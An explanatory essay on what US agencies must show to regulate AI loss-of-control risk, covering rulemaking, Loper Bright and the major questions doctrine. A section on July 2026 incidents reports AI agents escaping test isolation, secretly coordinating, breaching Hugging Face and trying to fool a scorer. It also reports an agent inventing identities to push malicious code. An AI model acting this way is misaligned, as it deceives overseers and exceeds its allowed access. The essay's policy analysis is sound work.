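# What US Agencies Must Show to Regulate Unlikely but Catastrophic Risks, Including AI Loss of Control

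## How a federal safety rule is made, and what loss of control means

Federal agencies write most of the binding safety rules in the United States. Congress passes a statute that sets a goal, such as safe workplaces or clean air, and an agency works out the limits, tests and deadlines that companies must meet. These rules have the force of law, and a company that breaks one can be fined or ordered to stop the activity. Because voters do not elect the officials who write the rules, the law requires an agency to have authority from Congress, to hear objections and answer the serious ones, and to defend its reasoning in court if the rule is challenged.

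Courts and presidents worked out many of those conditions in disputes over harms that had already happened, such as cancers among factory workers or deaths in car crashes. These conditions are poorly suited to catastrophes that are very unlikely or have never occurred, such as AI loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's or operator's control and nobody can readily stop or correct it.

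### An imaginary rule, from statute to lawsuit

A hypothetical rule could require developers of the largest AI models to test each new model for loss of control before deploying it, and to keep a working means of shutting it down. The testing duty resembles a proposal by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers assess a model's dangerous capabilities and controllability, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. They suggested identifying the relevant models, at first, by the computing power used to train them, but conceded that their definition of such models was not precise enough for a regulation.

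A federal safety rule begins with an enabling statute, the act of Congress that gives an agency the power to make a particular kind of rule. No agency has a general power to make the country safer. If no statute covers the risk, the rule should stop there, and an agency that continues anyway gives its opponents their best argument in court. Congress can also stop a rule by not passing the statute it needs, or by forbidding the agency to spend money on the rule.

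Once a statute authorizes it to act, the agency drafts a proposed rule. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs most federal rulemaking, requires the agency to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, stating its legal authority and the substance of the proposal. An agency may skip this notice for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read the exception narrowly, and a danger that may be years away would be unlikely to qualify.

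At this point the agency's own leadership can drop the idea for almost any policy reason, and so, in effect, can the President. The President's power grew in June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may no longer shield the heads of expert agencies from removal by the President (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). If a commission pursued the imaginary rule against the President's wishes, the President could remove its commissioners before any court reviewed the rule.

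Before the notice appears, a significant proposal goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small part of the White House budget office. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 set up the present form of this review in 1993. A rule is significant if it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or if it raises novel legal or policy issues, so the imaginary rule would qualify even if compliance were cheap. A February 2025 order extended the review to independent agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission, which earlier presidents had mostly left out.

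The agency then takes public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days and sometimes longer. Anyone may comment. Commenters cannot veto a rule, but the agency must answer every significant objection, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignores one. The agency also cannot issue a final rule that commenters had no reason to expect from the proposal. If it proposed testing and then added a licensing scheme, it would probably have to open a new comment period.

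All this takes time. Caputo gives the example of the federal limit on fine soot particles in the air, which the Environmental Protection Agency revised in 2024. The agency needed three years to change one number. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the APA requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The agency also had advantages that the imaginary rule would lack: an existing standard to revise, a statute written for the purpose, and decades of health studies.

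The draft final rule then returns to OIRA, which normally has 90 days to review it. Its staff check whether the benefits justify the costs and whether the rule conflicts with the President's priorities or another agency's plans. OIRA can send a draft back for reconsideration, though agencies often withdraw it first or negotiate the text. The President settles disputes that neither side will drop, and an agency that loses cannot appeal further. The review is a political check, and a company cannot sue an agency for breaking the executive order because the order gives outsiders no enforceable rights.

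After a rule clears OIRA, the agency publishes the final version in the Federal Register. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both houses of Congress can cancel a new rule by simple majority, for any reason, if the President signs the resolution or Congress overrides a veto. The agency may not then issue a rule in substantially the same form unless a later statute authorizes it. Presidents seldom agree to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the rules most at risk are those an outgoing administration finishes in its last months.

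The last stage is a lawsuit, in which a developer that the rule covers, or its trade association, asks a federal court to set the rule aside. The challenger can argue that the agency went beyond its statute, and since *Loper Bright* in 2024 judges decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency's reading. It can invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency claiming power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. It can argue that the agency made a procedural error, such as leaving a comment unanswered. Or it can call the rule arbitrary and capricious, meaning that the agency did not reason from the evidence to its decision. Success on one of these grounds may be enough to overturn the whole rule.

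People who want a rule have much weaker legal tools than people who want to stop one. They can petition an agency to act, but the agency may refuse, and courts review refusals leniently. They can sue over a rule they think is too weak, but only if they can show a concrete injury of their own, which is hard for a disaster that has not happened.

### Whom these tests bind

The APA and the executive order apply to federal agencies but not to Congress, which could impose the imaginary rule's two duties by statute. Congress would need no comment period, cost-benefit analysis or scientific record, and courts uphold ordinary economic legislation if they can think of any rational basis for it. The Constitution still limits Congress, for instance where a law restricts speech.

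These tests don't apply to states either. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in 2025. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) says the law includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. California's legislature did not first have to prove to a federal court that such incidents were likely. Congress can still override a state law, however, and a court can find that it burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

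### What counts as loss of control

Researchers and legislators do not agree on a definition of loss of control. The definition matters for a rule because an agency must show that its evidence concerns the risk its statute names. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, reserves the term for cases where advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, defines it far more broadly, to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond the scope its designers intended, or subverts oversight. Much of that is an everyday software problem. An agency working under the bill's definition could prove that loss of control has already occurred, but would then have to explain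 why it matters. Under the Singapore definition, the risk is plainly serious, but the agency would lack proof of it.

Stix and colleagues deal with this by dividing the term into degrees, according to how many people an event harms and how hard it is to interrupt:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
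- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction.

The working definition here, a system that nobody can readily stop or correct, starts roughly where deviation ends.

Some writers also count slow losses of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes cases where people depend on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or can no longer agree to switch it off. Testing one model before release would not reveal this, so the imaginary rule does not cover it.

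### The incidents of July 2026

Until July 2026, nearly all the evidence came from laboratory experiments. That month, in two events, AI agents (models set up to carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) acted against outside parties without being instructed to.

The larger one began in a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents working on a difficult cybersecurity evaluation, under reduced safeguards and supposedly cut off from the internet and from each other. They found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research group METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, reports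 roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

METR's figures are based on a limited investigation. Its investigators spent six days on site, and OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. There was so much material that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called often unreliable. Still, METR took no payment for the work, and OpenAI's own account agrees on the main facts. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and reported no effect on its customers' data.

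The second event took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a human maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. No agent escaped its test environment, since AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and had the developers' filters turned off. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

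No loss of control of an AI system, including these two incidents, has caused a mass-casualty event, and both incidents were recoverable. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI contained its agents soon after it understood what they were doing. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, both look more like deviation than anything worse, though the Hugging Face breach comes closer to the next category. But OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity only on July 19, eleven days after the agents had got onto the internet. On June 27, before the breach, a monitoring tool had flagged earlier activity of the same kind, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A well-drafted rule would therefore have to cover monitoring as well as shutdown, since a means of shutdown is of little use if staff don't know they should use it.

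The breach exposes a second gap in the imaginary rule. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a duty to test before deployment would not have applied to it. The agents also did the damage during a test. The drafters would have to define "deployment" to include use inside the company, or put safety conditions on the testing itself.

### What remains a projection

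The step from these events to a catastrophe is still an inference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a wide expert review from February, says such a catastrophe would require a system with several relevant capabilities, a tendency to use them against human intentions, and a setting that gives it the access to do serious damage. The review judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because they could not combine such capabilities over long periods in real environments. The July events weakened that reason, because agents combined capabilities for days against a company's live systems, although with safeguards reduced.

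Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control of an AI system, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole capability, and produced findings that would hold outside the experiment. They rated the evidence as a whole "weakly plausible". Deception had the broadest support, while the only two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

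The July incidents supply some of what those experiments lacked, since they affected real companies and people. Uuk and colleagues looked only at models available up to mid-2025, which they already describe as a generation behind. By the end of a rulemaking as slow as the one on soot, developers would have long since replaced the models in its record.

### A small probability and an unknown one

"Weakly plausible" is a grade for evidence. Uuk and colleagues say that it is not an estimate of probability and does not mean that the risk is unlikely. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, when he separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. The legal tests treat risk and uncertainty differently.

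Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion (all figures here are invented). If long records show that its probability is one in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and a rule that halves the probability is worth $50 million a year. An agency can compare that benefit with the rule's cost, and a judge can check the arithmetic. Now suppose experts can say only that the probability is between one in 100 and one in ten million a year. The same rule is then worth anywhere from $50,000 to $5 billion a year. More careful arithmetic can't narrow that range, because it comes from uncertainty about the probability.

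Loss of control is a case of uncertainty in this sense. Agents misbehaved in 10 of the 122 AISI runs, or about 8 percent, but that figure describes a particular mix of models on a particular task with the filters off. By AISI's counts, nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, a rate of about 21 percent for that model. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere. Nobody has data on how often misbehavior leads to a disaster that people cannot halt. AI systems also change too fast for a clean record to put an upper limit on the probability, as it could for reactors of one design, which stay roughly the same from year to year.

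A known probability may be too small to meet a legal test. If the probability is unknown, the agency may have no figure to compare with the test's threshold. This can happen under a statute that requires a finding of significant risk, as the Supreme Court read one to do in the 1980 *Benzene* case. In cost-benefit review, the agency also has no probability to multiply by the size of the harm. Some statutes require less and let an agency act on a danger it can reasonably anticipate. Under those statutes, uncertainty alone does not defeat a rule, provided the agency explains how the evidence led to its decision.

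More research would narrow the range, but perhaps not by enough. Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, no one should release a model onto the open internet to find out whether it can spread too far to be recalled. They conclude that regulators should expect different evidence for different types of risk. A US agency can follow that advice only as far as its enabling statute allows.

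## Finding a statute that covers the risk after the end of Chevron deference

Congress passed most federal safety statutes before anyone had built a large AI model, so an agency that wanted to issue the hypothetical testing-and-shutdown rule would probably have to argue that an older statute covers AI. For forty years, courts usually accepted such an argument if it was reasonable, but since June 2024 they have had to decide for themselves whether it is correct.

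### Chevron and its replacement

Chevron deference takes its name from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of air pollution, but Congress had not made clear whether a source was each piece of equipment or a whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the whole plant, so a company could add a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld that choice using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question, and enforced Congress's answer if it had. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even when the judges would have read the statute differently.

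An agency could also change its reading later, for instance after an election, and courts would judge the new reading just as leniently. The justices later justified this deference by presuming that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute that an agency administers, it prefers that the agency fill it rather than a court.

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled Chevron by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the APA, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He wrote that Congress may leave an ambiguity by accident, so an ambiguity does not prove that Congress wanted the agency to resolve it. In his view, every statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it, and judges must find it. They cannot accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable, since "if it is not the best, it is not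 permissible". Judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy, because the APA separately requires it.

An agency's reading of a statute now carries weight only to the extent that it persuades the court. Under this standard, from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges consider how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether its view has stayed consistent. In *Loper Bright* (2024), Chief Justice Roberts added that an agency's reading may be especially useful if the agency has held it since around the time the statute was enacted, or if it depends on facts within the agency's expertise.

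An agency that interprets a 1970s statute to cover AI models for the first time in 2026 has no long-held view to cite, though it may know far more than a judge about how the models behave. Federal appeals courts disagree about how much weight Skidmore gives to an agency's reading of a statute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), by a lawyer who worked on the fishing companies' briefs, argues that an agency's reading deserves respect only as evidence of what the words meant to the public when the statute was enacted. If courts agree, an agency's knowledge of how AI works in 2026 will do little to support its reading of a 1970s statute.

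The Court did not overturn its earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron. Those decisions protect many existing programs, but an agency regulating AI models for the first time would have none to rely on.

### When Congress leaves the choice to the agency

Congress can still give an agency discretion, and where it has, the best reading of the statute is that the choice belongs to the agency. Roberts noted that Congress sometimes tells an agency to define a term. For example, licensed nuclear facilities must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. He also cited statutes in which Congress lets an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or uses flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

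Under such a statute, the judge decides how far the agency's discretion extends and whether the agency stayed within it. If it did, the judge asks only whether the agency reasoned properly, which is easier to show than that it made the best choice. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation denies that this brings Chevron back, because a court must now find a real delegation and mark its limits, whereas before it could treat any ambiguity as a delegation. But the foundation concedes that a determined judge could find delegations freely and so reintroduce something like the old deference.

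Many statutes let an agency issue whatever rules it needs to carry them out, but that general power is probably not enough. According to a panelist in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, it does not by itself lead courts to defer, though a grant that also gives the agency some discretion can. However, *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), an essay in the Harvard Law Review's online Forum, points out that a statute may still delegate interpretive authority without spelling it out in "pellucid terms".

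### "Unreasonable risk" under both regimes

Federal statutes on consumer products, chemicals and motor vehicles all use the phrase "unreasonable risk". Suppose a simplified statute of this kind, passed in 1975, lets an agency set safety standards for any "product" that presents "an unreasonable risk of injury to the public". The agency uses it to issue the imaginary rule, and AI developers sue. To win, the agency must show that an AI model is a product, that loss of control is a risk of injury, and that the risk is unreasonable.

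Under Chevron, the court would first have asked whether the Congress of 1975 had said anything about AI models, which it had not. "Product" might mean only physical goods or anything a company makes and supplies, including software. Both readings are reasonable, so the court would probably have accepted whichever the agency chose. The agency would have had similar freedom to decide what counts as a risk of injury. A later administration could have adopted the narrower reading, dropped the rule, and received the same deference.

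After *Loper Bright*, the judge has to decide what "product" means. The judge could consult dictionaries from the 1970s and the rest of the statute. If the statute mentions factories, packaging and warning labels, Congress probably had physical goods in mind. The developers could add that the agency had not regulated software for fifty years. The agency could reply that a statute with a fixed meaning can still apply to new things, as a 1975 law on "vehicles" would cover a car designed last year. Both arguments are reasonable, but a reasonable reading is no longer enough for the agency to win.

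The change matters even more for AI models that a company never sells, such as the OpenAI prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Under Chevron, an agency might have persuaded a court that "product" could reasonably include a prototype used inside the company. Now it must persuade the court that this is the best reading, which seems much harder.

The agency might also argue that the dispute is partly factual. Whether something is a "product" depends on what it is and how people use it, and an agency can investigate both. In some cases from the 1940s, the Supreme Court deferred to agencies on similar questions, such as whether newspaper sellers were "employees" under a labor statute. It is unsettled whether courts can still do so after *Loper Bright*. Writing for the majority, Roberts described those cases as limited to particular facts and said the Court had not followed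 them consistently. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that deferring on such mixed questions of law and fact would preserve much of Chevron, and that she doubted the majority intended that.

If the court does decide that a model is a product, the word "unreasonable" helps the agency. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court gave "reasonable" as an example of flexible wording, so a judge would probably find that Congress left the agency to decide how much risk is too much, given the severity of the harm and the cost of preventing it. *Loper Bright* changes little on that question, because the agency must still make a reasonable judgment and explain it well, as it had to under *Chevron*.

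The court still sets the limits of that discretion. The agency could not use this statute to prevent job losses, because losing a job is not an injury under the statute. It is less clear whether "risk" covers a danger whose probability nobody knows. Developers would argue that a risk is something an agency can estimate at least roughly, and that loss of control is too speculative to qualify. The agency would argue that people ordinarily speak of risks they cannot measure. A court could treat this as a question about the meaning of "risk" and answer it without deference, or as a judgment about evidence that Congress left to the agency. The agency would have a much better chance of winning under the second approach.

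### Gun kits and broadband

Two rulings from early 2025 show courts applying older statutes to newer products without Chevron. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court considered a 2022 rule that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had issued under the Gun Control Act of 1968. The rule addressed "ghost guns", weapons without serial numbers that people can assemble at home from kits. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, concluded that the Act covered at least some of the kits.

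The Act's wording helped the agency because it covers any weapon that is designed to fire a projectile or "may readily be converted" to do so, the ABA Journal reported. Congress had described the danger partly by what an object could become, so some kits fit the description even if nobody in 1968 had them in mind. But the challengers had attacked the whole rule at once, and the justices left open the possibility that it might not apply to particular ghost guns, Howe explains in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on "ghost guns"*. An AI rule could likewise survive a challenge to the whole rule and still fail when a developer challenges its application to a particular system.

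The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lost its case over net neutrality rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. The rules depended on classifying broadband as a "telecommunications service," which the Communications Act of 1934, as amended, regulates heavily, rather than an "information service," which it regulates very little. On January 2, 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an information service and struck down the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025).

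Under Chevron, the FCC put broadband in one category and later in the other, and appeals courts upheld both choices. *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, notes that courts had deferred to the FCC's earlier orders. This time, the Sixth Circuit considered whether it was bound by *Brand X*, a 2005 Supreme Court decision made under Chevron, and then read the statute to find the best interpretation for itself.

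Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference in wording suggests that courts may find it easier to extend a statute that describes what a dangerous thing can do than one that names categories of technology. The invented 1975 statute does some of each. "Unreasonable risk" describes a danger in general terms and could cover a new one, but "product" is a category that may leave out AI models.

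### Counting wins and losses

Several researchers have counted how agencies have done since *Loper Bright*. The most detailed breakdown comes from Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*. They examined 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months that applied some part of the new approach in substance. They counted a win whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of its statute, even if it overturned the rule for another reason. Agencies won 52 of the 91 cases, or 57 percent, but their success depended heavily on how the court treated the statute:

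| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron decision settled it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The court found the text unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The court found that Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court found the best reading of an ambiguous text in some other way | 49 | 27 (55%) |

An agency should not treat the 89 percent as its chance of winning once it finds a flexible word in its statute, because a judge's view of whether the rule is lawful may influence whether the judge finds discretion or calls the text clear. Goodwin and Holm also found terms, such as "crime of child abuse", that arguably granted discretion but that courts did not treat that way. Skidmore made little difference to the results. Courts considered its factors in 15 of the 49 cases in the last row, and agencies won eight of those. In a few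 cases judges used the factors against the agency, for instance because it had departed from its past practice. An agency that had never regulated AI could face the same criticism.

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker 2017), the usual comparison for the years under Chevron, studied 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing Chevron. The courts upheld 71 percent of them. The rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when a court applied Chevron than when it did not.

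The fall in agencies' win rate from 71 to 57 percent probably reflects a real disadvantage, but its size is uncertain. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published appellate decisions, warns that win rates can mislead about the effect of deference law for many reasons, including that people change their behavior when the law changes. Agencies may write more cautious rules, and opponents may bring weaker cases because they expect judges to be more receptive. John Chisholm, in a newspaper article quoted in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *John Chisholm Recounts Loper Bright After Two Years* (2026), says agencies now revise and defend their rules more carefully. If so, the win rate would understate the effect of *Loper Bright*, because it leaves out the rules that agencies never issued.

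The type of agency action matters too. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reviewed the first six months of decisions, including all 111 from federal appeals courts that cited the case and 121 from district courts that discussed it seriously. Courts struck down new rules almost 84 percent of the time but upheld other agency actions more than 60 percent of the time. The imaginary AI rule would be a new rule, so the 84 percent figure is more relevant. But that figure is early, and Craig thinks many of those rules would have been vulnerable anyway. It may also count some rules more than once, because more than one court reviewed them.

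Other evidence suggests that agencies are winning at least as often as they did before Chevron was overturned. *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies*, a project in Ohio State University's online repository, compared 173 federal cases from before and after the decision and found that agency win rates rose by 8.5 percent. However, 45 of those cases involved the Board of Immigration Appeals, more than any other agency, and rulings on individual immigrants are a poor guide to how a court would treat a new safety rule for an industry. Justice Department lawyers have also said that agencies are still doing well in court. One told the panel covered by Thomson Reuters that win rates were "pretty consistent", and *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero 2026) reported a similar assessment of the appeals courts. But those lawyers represent the agencies,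 and both reports concern tax specialists or tax disputes.

### How much this matters for AI

Kagan listed rules on AI among the matters in which judges would now play "a commanding role". She argued that Congress cannot foresee every question a statute will raise, and that agencies are better equipped than courts to answer the technical ones. One of her examples was whether an alpha amino acid polymer counts as a "protein" under a statute that the Food and Drug Administration enforces. The agency's scientists can work on that question, but few judges would feel confident answering it. A judge might find it just as hard to say when a "defect" in an AI system begins. *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, published by the Center for Progressive Reform, which employs Goodwin and Holm, also objects on democratic grounds, because voters can hold a president responsible for an agency's reading of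 a statute but cannot vote out a federal judge.

Roberts answered that courts have always interpreted technical statutes with help from the parties and the agency's explanation. An expert on AI may know whether a model can evade shutdown without knowing what Congress meant by "product" in 1975. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation adds that the decision makes Congress take responsibility for legislating. The foundation sees the lower agency win rate that Goodwin and Holm found as a sign that Chevron had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers.

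Much of this disagreement is about what a court should do when Congress never considered the question, as the Congress of 1975 never considered AI models. Kagan would presume that Congress wanted the agency to decide. Roberts would have a judge find the best reading of the statute, and if that reading leaves AI out, the agency would have to ask Congress for a new law.

If Congress passes a statute that covers the risk, *Loper Bright* may matter very little. The statute could tell an agency to define which AI models it covers and to require "reasonable" means of shutting them down. A court would then respect the agency's choices within those terms, as it would have under *Chevron*. Explicit wording would also help with the major questions doctrine, under which an agency can lose even when its reading of an ordinary statute is plausible.

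Until Congress acts, an agency would have to rely on statutes written for other purposes, and the loss of deference is serious in those cases. Craig warns that the decision may constrain efforts to apply twentieth-century statutes to twenty-first-century issues. The claim that little has changed therefore depends on Congress acting.

A court's answer is also harder to undo than it was under Chevron. If a court holds that "product" includes AI models, a later administration may still repeal the rule as a matter of policy, but it will struggle to argue that the statute does not cover AI. If the court holds that "product" excludes them, a later administration that wants to regulate them will need a different statute, a new act of Congress, or a higher court that disagrees. An agency that brings a weak case therefore risks preventing later administrations from using the statute to regulate AI.

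## Checking whether the rule decides a major question

An agency that persuades a judge that "product" includes AI models can still lose under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress if the power the agency claims is important enough. General wording that covers the power often doesn't meet that standard. In his dissent from *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruling that ended President Trump's emergency tariffs, Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained that the doctrine changes the result only where a court would otherwise have upheld the government's reading of the statute. If the reading fails on ordinary grounds, the court doesn't need to apply the doctrine.

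*Loper Bright* ended the advantage agencies had in close cases. The major questions doctrine goes further and favors their opponents, but only when the stakes are high.

### Five agencies that lost

Between 2000 and 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against five agencies that had relied on broad wording to do something large:

| Case | Power the agency claimed | Wording it relied on | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
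| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | Food and Drug Administration: to regulate tobacco products | "Drugs", including articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" | The tobacco industry |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC): to halt evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases | Nearly $50 billion |
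| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA): to make large employers require vaccination or regular testing | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | EPA: to shift electricity generation away from coal | "Best system of emission reduction" | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Department of Education: to cancel student debt | Power to "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency | $430 billion |

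These readings were all plausible, since nicotine affects the body and closing coal plants reduces emissions. The agencies lost mainly because of the circumstances in which they claimed the power.

The Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly denied having any authority over tobacco, and this counted against it. The ruling delayed federal regulation of cigarettes by nine years, until Congress gave the agency that authority in 2009.

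In the eviction case, the justices doubted that Congress had put a public health agency in charge of landlord-tenant relations. The statute listed examples of what the CDC could do, such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the majority read its general wording to cover only measures that act directly on the disease. In the OSHA case, the majority held that Congress had told the agency to set workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures. OSHA had never adopted a broad public health rule of this kind in its half century.

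Vladeck, a law professor who opposes the doctrine, objects in *212. The Gorsuch-Kagan Tariffs Exchange* that the statutes contain neither of these limits. Congress let the CDC take measures that in its judgment "may be necessary". It also told OSHA to issue an emergency standard if workers faced "grave danger" from "new hazards" and needed the standard to protect them. OSHA lost despite that wording, which an agency worried about AI might hope to have in its own statute.

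EPA had found its power over coal in what the Court called a "previously little-used backwater" of the Clean Air Act, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass laws authorizing something similar. In the student loan case, the Court also rejected the government's argument that Congress had written the statute to give the Secretary of Education discretion in unforeseeable emergencies.

A large rule can survive, as one did in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). The Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers, although the statute referred only to safety requirements for healthcare facilities, not to vaccines. States commonly required vaccinations for such workers, and the federal government already required other precautions. OSHA's failed rule targeted the same disease but was less like what that agency already did.

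### What courts look for

Judges first consider whether the claimed power is large enough to require clear authorization. They look at the money involved, the number of people affected and how fiercely the public and Congress have argued over the issue. No justice has set a threshold for any of these.

They then consider whether Congress clearly granted the power. In *Learning Resources*, Kavanaugh drew four considerations from the earlier cases:

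- whether the agency has discovered a new power in an old statute;
- how the agency interpreted the statute in the past;
- whether the action fits the agency's mission and expertise;
- whether the agency relies on an obscure or cryptic provision.

The two stages overlap in practice, because a judge may treat a power's novelty as evidence both that it is major and that Congress did not grant it. Justice Neil Gorsuch uses nearly the same list but warns that it is not exhaustive and that an agency can satisfy one item and still lose. His example is the tobacco case, where the power may have been within the agency's expertise but nobody had found it in the statute for decades.

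Congress does not have to use particular words. Gorsuch wrote that "tax on imported goods" would have authorized tariffs just as well as the word "tariff." Kavanaugh thought this still amounted to requiring particular words.

### The tariff ruling

President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and set a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

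Only three of the six used the major questions doctrine to reach that result. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century. When Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds limits, such as a 15 percent cap and a 150-day period. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and had claimed that the resulting trade deals could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts used these figures to argue that the stakes were far larger than in the earlier cases.

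Justice Elena Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough. IEEPA combines nine verbs with 11 kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible actions, and Kagan noted that none of the other 98 involves raising revenue. She also considered whether Congress had ever delegated such a power or was likely to. Gorsuch said that she was applying the major questions doctrine without naming it. Kagan replied that she had not adopted the doctrine.

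Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have upheld the tariffs. He agreed that they were a major question but found that Congress had clearly authorized them. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, and a court later upheld it under an earlier statute. Two years after that ruling, Congress repeated the statute's relevant words in IEEPA. Kavanaugh also argued separately that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

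The major questions part of Roberts's opinion does not bind lower courts, because only three justices supported it. *West Virginia* and *Nebraska* still bind them, because those were majority decisions. The dissenters also accept the doctrine. Kavanaugh called himself "a strong proponent" of it, and his objection concerned foreign affairs, not rules for American companies. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, counted four opinions that embrace the doctrine in different ways. Six of the nine justices therefore accept it in some form. If the other three voted to uphold an AI rule, the agency would still need two of those six.

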